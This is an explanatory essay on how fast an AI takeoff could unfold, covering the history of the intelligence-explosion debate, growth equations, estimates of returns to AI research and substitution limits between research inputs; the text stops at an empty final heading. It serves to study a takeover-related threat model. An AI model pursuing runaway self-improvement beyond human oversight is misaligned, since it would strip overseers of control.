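# Smooth or abrupt AI takeoff, and how far research inputs can replace one another

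## What smooth and abrupt mean, and what AI research is made of

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with AI research to far exceeding the human researchers who do it. During that period, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. It is an open question whether this feedback will produce nearly linear progress, steady exponential growth or a sharp acceleration. Writers call the gentler paths smooth and the others abrupt, but they don't all define these words the same way.

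Leading AI companies are well on their way to having AI systems write most of their code, run many of their tests and propose some of their research ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the AI company Anthropic that the code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Next year's models will be built with better AI help than this year's. Progress might still continue at its present pace, because the remaining problems are harder and absorb the extra help. It might speed up somewhat and then hold steady at the faster pace. Or it might keep accelerating, with each model arriving sooner than the last and bringing a bigger improvement. The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and on how far one research input can replace another that has run short.

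### Short, accelerating, or a jump

A takeoff can be abrupt because it takes little calendar time. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measured the time from when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the stronger AI needs 10,000 times as much "effective compute", meaning training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, that increase takes 5.7 years. If it grows a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible, it takes two. The gap may also be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs about ten times the training computation. At hundredfold yearly growth, a tenfold increase takes six months. The estimates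 are old and Davidson called them shaky, but even if they are wrong, a takeoff can be over within a year without any change in the growth rate or any single large step.

Others use "abrupt" for a growth rate that keeps rising. If algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a fixed level of AI performance requires) triples every year, progress is fast but its growth rate is constant. The growth rate rises if the next tripling takes ten months and the one after it eight. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate rises with the level of the technology while outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, stay fixed. A company that speeds up because it keeps hiring doesn't meet this definition, since it would stop accelerating when the hiring stopped. If better algorithms can keep the acceleration going with hardware and staff held constant, it is usually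 called a software intelligence explosion.

The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, where the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, is mostly about this case, and its author doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The formula may fit well across many orders of magnitude and then fail when a factor it leaves out becomes dominant.

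The remaining meaning of "abrupt" is a jump, in which one system lands far above the trend set by its predecessors. The standard illustration is again the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar in gross anatomy but whose achievements are very different. One lucky idea could produce a jump without any feedback. But feedback always comes in steps, because somebody has to design and train a model before it can help with the next one. Every release is therefore a small jump, and whether to call it abrupt depends on how it compares with the steps before it.

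### Where the question comes from

The question goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues dispute the "unquestionably", because even if a machine designs a better successor, the difficulty of the next improvement may have grown by more than the successor's ability. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared self-improving AI to an investor who reinvests the interest on a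 bond. He thought such a loop should either slow to a halt or explode ("FOOM"), because only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would keep it in the "keyhole" between the two. Reinvesting a bond's interest produces only steady exponential growth, though. An explosion also requires the rate of return to improve, and nobody in 2008 had measured how narrow the keyhole was. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. In June 2011 the two debated the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*).

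Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, shifted the debate to the years before very powerful AI exists. Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would be easier to build and already enormously useful. Weaker systems should therefore transform the economy first, and should also improve themselves first, only more slowly. Christiano thought the best counterargument was the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans, but found it weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful at science, whereas developers select every generation of AI for usefulness. Christiano called the gradual path "slow takeoff". Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, complains that readers take this to mean that takeoff will happen later. If anything, the gradual path may lead to powerful AI sooner, because AI would contribute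 to AI development from early on. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

### The yardstick

Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that many forecasters adopted: world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so even the slow case would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The test can also miss gradual progress in AI. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that if AI makes up a tiny part of the economy until late in its development, output can barely move and then leap while the technology improves gradually. Output can also lag behind rapid progress in AI. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, but about ten years for businesses to put such AI to work, provided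 that it does what its makers intend.

Even for the technology itself, the shape of progress depends on the measure used. In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly constant rate, so their progress is linear in Elo and exponential in strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this example to show that ranking AI systems from worse to better does not determine how far apart to place them on a scale.

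The same ambiguity affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds by putting results from many benchmarks on one scale. Cunningham and colleagues put its slope at about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computation, and they assume that better algorithms count the same as more computation. On those figures a tripling of efficiency is worth 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7.1 points, whether it is the first tripling or the tenth. Here are three paths of efficiency that all begin with a tripling, with training computation held fixed:

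| Path of efficiency | Efficiency after 1, 2 and 3 years (start = 1) | Index points gained after 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the same amount each year | 3, 5, 7 | 7.1, 10.5, 12.6 |
| Triples each year | 3, 9, 27 | 7.1, 14.3, 21.4 |
| Growth rate rises by half each year | 3, 15.6, 185 | 7.1, 17.9, 33.9 |

The straight line on the index is the middle row, steady exponential growth. Someone who predicts "near-linear progress" is therefore predicting that efficiency will keep multiplying if they mean the index, but a sharp slowdown if they mean efficiency itself. The two forecasts differ by a factor of almost four after three years and by far more after ten, so "near-linear" means little unless the forecaster states the scale.

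A logarithmic scale also makes an approaching explosion harder to see. If efficiency is inversely proportional to the time left before some final date, it rises thirtyfold between one year and twelve days before that date. The index gains 22 points over that period, about as many as it would gain in three years at the ordinary rate of tripling every year. The climb looks vertical on a logarithmic scale only at the very end.

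### What goes into AI research

One advantage of efficiency as a yardstick is that research produces it directly. The inputs to that research are human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments. Laboratories use training computation and data afterwards, to turn their improved methods into a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures used here.

| Input | What it contributes | Public figures |
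|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Choice of problems, judgement of results, and whatever AI cannot yet do | Total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025; researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models |
| AI researchers, running on inference compute | Code, literature search, analysis, some of the ideas | No spending figures; OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months |
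| Experimental compute | Trial models that show whether an idea works | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 |
| Training compute | The final model | The other 10% or so; training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 |
| Data | Text, human demonstrations and practice environments to learn from | Hardly any estimates of spending |

One project shows how these inputs fit together. A researcher might suspect that reordering the training data would let a model perform equally well with 10% less computation. Picking this hunch over fifty others takes research taste, the skill of telling which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. AI agents then search earlier results for anything similar and write the code, which uses inference compute. Next, the laboratory trains a few dozen small models with and without the change, which uses experimental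 compute. It has to test at several sizes because a trick may help only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that progress in algorithms for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has been about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. A laboratory that can run only small tests would miss part of that gain.

If the idea survives, it goes into the next large training run, along with data and training compute. It raises efficiency by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The finished model then helps choose, code and analyse the next project, so the output of AI research also becomes an input to it.

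The three kinds of compute are largely the same chips doing different jobs. A laboratory can move chips from experiments to AI researchers in an afternoon, but those chips then stop testing ideas. Adding human researchers takes much longer. So when AI labour suddenly becomes plentiful, the other inputs will not keep up by themselves, and it matters a great deal how well AI labour can substitute for them.

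### How one input replaces another

Economists describe such relations with elasticities. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If research effort R depends on research labour N as R = N^0.5, the elasticity is 0.5, so 1% more labour increases research effort by about 0.5%. Ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

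The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Let N be research labour, human and AI together, and E experimental compute. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use σ% more labour per unit of compute. When σ is zero, the ratio stays the same because the work needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is very large, the laboratory drops the more expensive input almost entirely. Inputs are called complements when σ is below 1, in which case the scarce one limits output, and substitutes when σ is above 1, in which case the plentiful one can take over.

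The simplest formula with a constant σ is the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

R = [w·N^ρ + (1 − w)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to experiments. If both inputs start at 1 and the laboratory spends its money well, w is also labour's share of the research budget at the start. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use the same formula for machines and workers in the whole economy. They write ε for the elasticity of substitution and give the exponent as ρ = (ε − 1)/ε. In the present notation that is ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and turned round it becomes

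σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The conversion from ρ to σ follows from the formula. One more unit of labour adds w/(1 − w) × (N/E)^(ρ − 1) times as much research effort as one more unit of experiments. A cost-minimising laboratory adjusts its mix until this ratio equals the ratio of the two prices. When the relative price of labour falls by 1%, N/E therefore rises by 1/(1 − ρ) per cent, which is σ. The exponent 1/ρ is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 the formula approaches N^w × E^(1 − w), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

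Now give both inputs equal weight, start each at 1, and let labour grow while experimental compute stays where it is:

| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Very large | 1 | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |

A simple project schedule illustrates the row for σ = 0.5. Say the data-ordering project takes forty days, twenty for thinking and coding and twenty for waiting on training runs. Tenfold faster labour cuts the first twenty days to two, so the project takes twenty-two days and the speedup is 40/22, or about 1.8. Infinitely fast labour would still leave the twenty days of waiting, so the speedup can't exceed 2. In a real laboratory, researchers might use the waiting time to plan fewer and better runs, and to the extent that this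 works, σ is higher than 0.5.

The weight matters about as much as σ. If labour carries 90% of the weight and σ is again 0.5, tenfold labour multiplies research effort by 5.3 and the ceiling rises to 10. Over that tenfold range, complements weighted heavily towards labour give almost the same results as perfect substitutes with equal weights. The two differ clearly only when labour increases further.

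The elasticity of research effort with respect to labour also changes as labour grows, unless σ is exactly 1. In the table, it starts at 0.5 in every row with σ above zero. After the tenfold increase in labour, it falls to 0.09 for σ = 0.5 and rises to 0.91 for perfect substitutes. So when σ is below 1, an elasticity measured while AI labour is scarce will overstate how much the same percentage increase in labour adds to research effort once AI labour is abundant.

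## The feedback loop and diminishing returns

In the simplest version of the feedback loop, AI does all the research, and research labour is the only input that can limit progress. Labour then has all the weight in the CES formula (w = 1), which no longer depends on experiments. No real laboratory works like this, but the case is worth solving first because progress can slow down even when experiments are not a constraint.

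In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson use a toy laboratory to show when progress accelerates. Its computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows although the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers per doubling grows by less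 than a factor of two each time.

### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this race with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply it to software in *Estimating Idea Production*:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

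g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

The duplication parameter λ determines how much extra effort raises the growth rate at a given moment. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some of them repeat each other's work. The difficulty parameter β determines how much growth slows as the easy ideas run out. With β = 0.5, once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces only 2^(−0.5), or about 0.7, of the earlier growth rate. The toy laboratory has λ = 1. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, 2^β = 3 and β is about 1.58, and if it takes 1.5 times as many, β is about 0.58.

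As long as humans do the research, research effort R doesn't depend on efficiency A. If effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, settles where rising effort offsets diminishing returns, at λ·g_R = β·g_A. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r. On such a path, efficiency doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

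Now AI takes over, on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how little computing it takes to run an AI researcher, then doubling A doubles the number of researchers, and R = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

g = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. It stays constant if λ and β are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

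This condition states the objection to Good's "unquestionably" exactly. Machines that design better machines make research effort rise with A, but that alone doesn't make λ greater than β. As Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) points out, loops of this kind sometimes accelerate. More people find more ways of growing food, which feeds more people, and from the year 0 to 2000 the successive doublings of world population took roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. But that acceleration depended on the returns in that particular loop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Good's explosion likewise depends on the size of r. The paper describes the estimates as inconclusive, but hyperbolic growth as plausible enough to prepare for.

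### Just past the threshold

Let s = β − λ, let efficiency start at 1, and let c be its initial growth rate. The equation becomes dA/dt = c·A^(1−s). Collecting A on one side and integrating gives (A^s − 1)/s = c·t, and therefore

A = (1 + s·c·t)^(1/s)

At s = 1 this is the straight line 1 + c·t. As s approaches 0 it becomes the exponential e^(c·t). When s is negative, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(|s|·c), and efficiency goes to infinity. Growth therefore changes continuously from linear to exponential to hyperbolic as s falls from 1 to below 0.

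The formula also gives the length of each doubling. Going from A to 2A takes A^s·(2^s − 1)/(s·c), so each doubling takes 2^s, or 2^(β−λ), times as long as the last. The following cases all have λ = 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one month:

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months for ten doublings | Months for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.76 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
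| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.07 | 13.9 | no limit |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 2 | 1,023 | no limit |

With r = 3, infinitely many doublings take only about four times as long as the first one, which is abrupt. With r = 1.2, they take about fifteen times as long. If the first doubling took a year, the next two would take 11.2 and 10.4 months, which would be hard to tell from exponential growth in a plot of the data. The point where growth becomes infinite would still be more than a decade away. When r is below 1, progress technically fizzles, but r = 0.86 still produces a thousandfold improvement in fourteen months if the first doubling takes one month. For the first year or so, the length of the first doubling matters more than whether r is slightly above or slightly below 1.

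Eth and Davidson make the same point with an example in which the first doubling takes one month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. These figures assume λ = 1, so when r is 3 each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, compared with 76% in the table for the same r. The percentages differ because the ratio of λ to β determines only whether growth speeds up, while how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them.

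### Estimates of the returns

Nobody has measured r for research that AI does alone. The estimates all come from research done by humans, and they compare progress in efficiency with growth in effort.

Erdil and colleagues got their best data from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate the Elo gain from each update, and a conversion rule treats about 99 Elo points as equivalent to a doubling of computing time. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where contributors try out proposed changes. They then estimated the λ and β that best explained progress from 2013 to 2024, allowing for noise and for jumps such as the program's adoption of neural networks in 2020. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value of r could be above 1.

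A common shortcut estimates r by dividing the average growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its number of tests grew 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut works well when growth has already settled at its long-run rate, but Stockfish's apparently hadn't. At the fitted value, 23% more tests a year would sustain only about 19% annual growth in efficiency, far below the 55% observed.

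For other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years and a count of authors publishing on the subject. They started from a wide distribution for r, with 90% of it between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on that single observation. The resulting estimates for r in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two older kinds of problem-solving software all have medians above 1 and wide ranges.

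Eth and Davidson drew on these results rather than fitting a new model, and added a rough calculation for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while computing jobs and degrees in the United States grew by about 7%, which implies an r of about 4. After allowing for gains that the efficiency figures leave out, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, they arrived at a range of 1 to 4. Because past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year, Eth and Davidson cut the range to 0.5–2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. According to Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) also adjusted their estimate in both directions and settled on 1.2, the value they used in their simulations of how fast an explosion might proceed.

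Two other estimates concern language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the single-observation method with published papers as the measure of effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used the shortcut, but tried to measure the efficiency relevant to the loop, which is how much computing it takes to run a model at a given level of performance. Prices of openly available models suggest that the computing needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. That figure rests on few models over a short period, so Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates based on training, which lowered it to 2.5-fold. Staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07.

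| Estimate | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program; tests run | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision; authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning; authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logical formulas; authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear optimisation; authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
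| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, with hardware growing | – | 1–4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, with hardware fixed | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models; laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

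Several rows of the table rest on the same few measurements of progress, and later writers often start from the fits by Erdil and colleagues, so the table provides less evidence than its number of rows suggests. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, takes a value of about 1.25 from those fits and sets λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32. If research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would then take 95% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take about eighteen times as long in total as the first.

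### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about which kind of efficiency has improved. The threshold of 1 applies when doubling A doubles the amount of research labour, which is true by definition only if A is the efficiency of running AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the computer-vision data are about training, and the reinforcement-learning data are about how much practice a system needs. If research effort rises as A^m rather than A, the condition becomes m·r > 1. More efficient training could make m larger than 1, because a laboratory can use the saved compute to train a more capable model, and one better researcher may contribute more than two ordinary ones. It could also make m smaller. There are hardly any data on m, so an r of 1.4 for training efficiency doesn't directly show whether the loop would accelerate.

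The estimate of r also depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which is uncertain. For language models, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from threefold a year, for pretraining alone, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. The natural logarithms of these rates are 1.1 and 2.3, so for the same growth in effort, the highest estimate gives an r more than twice as large as the lowest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. Much of the measured progress may also not be the kind the equation describes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of it might come from better data, and that a handful of changes whose benefit grows with the amount of training computation may account for much of the rest. Gains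 from those changes would be hard to repeat with computing held fixed.

The weakest part of estimating r is the measure of research effort. Most studies count people or their papers, which can bias the estimate in several ways, not all in the same direction. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard component of language models that owes a great deal to work in computer vision, which a count of only language researchers would miss. University researchers and their computing have probably grown more slowly than those of the companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. Counting only the researchers in a young field also lowers the estimate, because the field starts with almost no one and grows very fast.

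Leaving out computing has the opposite effect, because it credits staff with progress that computing helped to make. Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this using OpenAI figures from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, research computing by 1.3 and efficiency by 1.1. Dividing by staff growth alone gives r of about 1.3. Weighting computing at two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, raises the growth of effort to 1.15 and lowers r to 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend weighting inputs by spending, which seems clearly better than counting only staff. But this weighting changes the simplest case, in which research effort rises in proportion to AI labour. If computing has a weight of two thirds and stops growing, effort rises less than proportionally. When σ is 1, Ho and Whitfill therefore have to divide their estimates of r by three, which puts all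 of them below the threshold.

Even a perfect count of research effort would not show that the effort caused the progress. People join fields that are going well, and Erdil and colleagues could not find a way to remove this effect from the chess data. They also re-examined the best-known study of this kind, on productivity in the United States, where their own fit gives r of about 0.25. Researchers and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three for telling λ and β apart, and the data could not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference. The same problem affects most software fields. The ratio of λ to β may be fairly well known even when the two values, and therefore the difference between them, are uncertain. That difference sets the speed of any acceleration. For computer vision the median λ was 1.4, which would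 mean that two researchers working at once make more than twice the progress of one. Ho and Whitfill regard such values as unrealistic, though they hope that the ratio is still reliable.

Forethought puts the chance that software feedback alone would keep accelerating at about 50%, and the estimates of r support little more than that. They count against an r far below 1, such as the 0.25 for American productivity, provided that the computing for experiments keeps up, but they don't establish whether r is above or below 1. Using the simple model here also means extrapolating far beyond its data. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that multiplies by orders of magnitude within a few years, and it includes no limit on how much research can go on in parallel.

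### A reproduction number for improvements

An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the same test to improvements in AI. Each improvement makes later research more productive, and a fraction χ of that benefit survives evaluation, training and deployment, but the next improvement is harder to find. The paper defines a reproduction number as the surviving benefit divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

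This condition is closely related to r > 1. Burtsev measures capability by the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become, which corresponds to ln A here. A 1% rise in A increases research productivity by λ% and makes progress β% harder, so the reproduction number is χ·λ/β, or χ·r. If r is 1.2 but only 80% of the benefit reaches the next system (χ = 0.8), the reproduction number is 0.96 and the loop no longer accelerates. An AI that writes excellent code may therefore contribute little to the loop if its changes sit in a review queue.

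Burtsev also adds a delay, because an improvement can't help with research until a new system containing it is in use. However fast research goes, each cycle can multiply an extra gain by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. With a reproduction number of 3, the minimum is just under four months. The simple solution reaches infinity at a finite date only if it ignores this delay or the cycles keep getting shorter.

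More staff or more chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number, just as c and s are separate in the solution above. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold may still produce progress at an ordinary pace. Burtsev's simulations illustrate both points. Without feedback, the modelled system takes 72 years to get from broad human-level competence to far beyond it. Feedback that never pushes the reproduction number above 1 still shortens this to 53 years, and the strongest feedback shortens it to less than six months. The parameters are illustrative, so these times are not forecasts. In all of these runs, the number eventually drops towards zero because Burtsev assumes a ceiling near which further progress becomes extremely hard.

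When several laboratories learn from one another, the group's reproduction number can exceed 1 even if each member's own number is below 1, because an improvement at one company can raise productivity at a second, whose results then help the first. In one simulation, three such laboratories that share a lot go from human-level to far-superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, even though their baseline research effort is a quarter higher and the leading one starts with a reproduction number of exactly 1.

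## Research tasks that cannot replace one another

The simple feedback loop assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI can do only a fixed share α of the research tasks and people have to do the rest, while computing power for experiments is still not a limit. The benefit of plentiful AI labour then depends on whether extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another.

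### Many tasks in one formula

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extended the CES function from a few inputs to a whole range of tasks. They used it for the goods an economy produces and then for research, where their examples of tasks include obtaining data, analysing it and solving mathematical problems. Number the tasks from 0 to 1 and let x_i be the amount of work that goes into task i. Research effort is then

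R = (∫₀¹ x_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity σ now measures how easily one task can replace another. Aghion and colleagues concentrate on σ below 1, which makes ρ negative and the tasks complements. If σ were above 1, researchers would not be necessary, and in their model accumulating machines would produce explosive growth even without new automation.

Let L be the human research staff and X the AI labour, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. Within an automated task, one unit of AI labour replaces one researcher. If the laboratory spreads each kind of labour evenly over the tasks it works on, every automated task gets X/α and every human-only task gets L/(1 − α):

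R = [α·(X/α)^ρ + (1 − α)·(L/(1 − α))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Before AI arrives, the staff is spread over all the tasks and R equals L. The share α is therefore a share of the time people originally spent. Work that took a tenth of the staff's hours counts as a tenth of the tasks, however much code or text it produced.

The reason to prefer this formula is an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The same thing happens inside a laboratory. Suppose AI does half the tasks, its labour is worth 100 times that of the human staff, and σ is 0.5. Then 1% more human researchers raises research effort by 0.99%, while 1% more AI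 labour raises it by only 0.01%, because the slower human tasks limit the total.

### The ceiling on research effort

If AI labour becomes unlimited, the first term in the formula disappears, because a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. What remains is [(1 − α)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), or L·(1 − α)^((1−ρ)/ρ). Since 1 − ρ is 1/σ and ρ is −(1 − σ)/σ, the exponent simplifies to −1/(1 − σ), so the most that the laboratory can reach is

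R_max = L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli derives this bound for AI research. It assumes that people leave the tasks AI has taken over and move to the others, so that each remaining task gets 1/(1 − α) times as many people as before. If they can't move, each remaining task keeps its old staffing of L, and the ceiling is only L·(1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)). Being able to move is therefore always worth a factor of 1/(1 − α), whatever σ is. The table gives both ceilings as multiples of what the human staff could do alone:

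| Automated share α | σ = 0, people stay put | σ = 0, people move | σ = 0.5, people stay put | σ = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

If the tasks are needed in fixed proportions and nobody changes tasks, unlimited AI labour achieves nothing, because every project still needs the same amount of work from people who are already busy. Most laboratories are probably somewhere between the two cases. A programmer whose coding AI has taken over can start reviewing results next week, but may not have the research taste to choose the next direction. To reach a figure as high as 10,000, the laboratory also has to put its whole staff on one hundredth of the tasks, and a hundred people choosing experiments have to get a hundred times as much done as one.

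The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in the automation model GATE, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At α = 90% and with people free to move, the ceiling is 10 when σ is 0, about 370 when it is 0.61 and about 760,000 when it is 0.83. A laboratory would run out of AI labour long before it got near the last figure, so at high values of σ the amount of AI labour is the limit that matters.

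### The same limit in computing

Computer engineers have known a close relative of this ceiling since 1967 as Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a program can be split among N processors and the rest can't, the program runs faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/N)

If a program takes 100 seconds and 90 seconds of that work can be split among processors, ten processors cut the total to 19 seconds, a hundred cut it to 10.9, and no number of processors gets it below 10. Real programs do somewhat worse. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) points out that Amdahl's law, which gives these figures, ignores the time processors spend communicating and synchronising with one another.

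*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents. The agents correspond to processors, routine subtasks to the part of a program that can be split among them, and novel work to the part that can't. The speedup is again bounded by 1/(1 − p). This is the same as the ceiling for σ = 0 when people can move between tasks, because a program needs all its parts in fixed proportions and time saved on one part can be used for the others.

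Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, links Amdahl's law to a different value of σ, 0.5. Under the law, overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, and the CES function becomes a harmonic mean when σ is 0.5. The algebra is right, but this σ belongs with the column of the table in which people stay put, because the harmonic mean already includes the shift of time from fast parts to slow ones. Taking σ = 0.5 from Amdahl's law and then also letting staff move counts that shift twice. At α = 90%, this gives a ceiling of 100 instead of the law's 10.

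A laboratory can partly get round the limit by changing what it works on. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl, which says that extra processors are useful for larger problems even when they can't finish the old ones much sooner. A laboratory with plenty of AI labour could likewise take on many more routine projects, such as tuning and recombining known methods, while work that depends on new ideas sped up much less. Whether this counts as fast progress depends on how much of the improvement in algorithms comes from routine work.

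### The gain comes late

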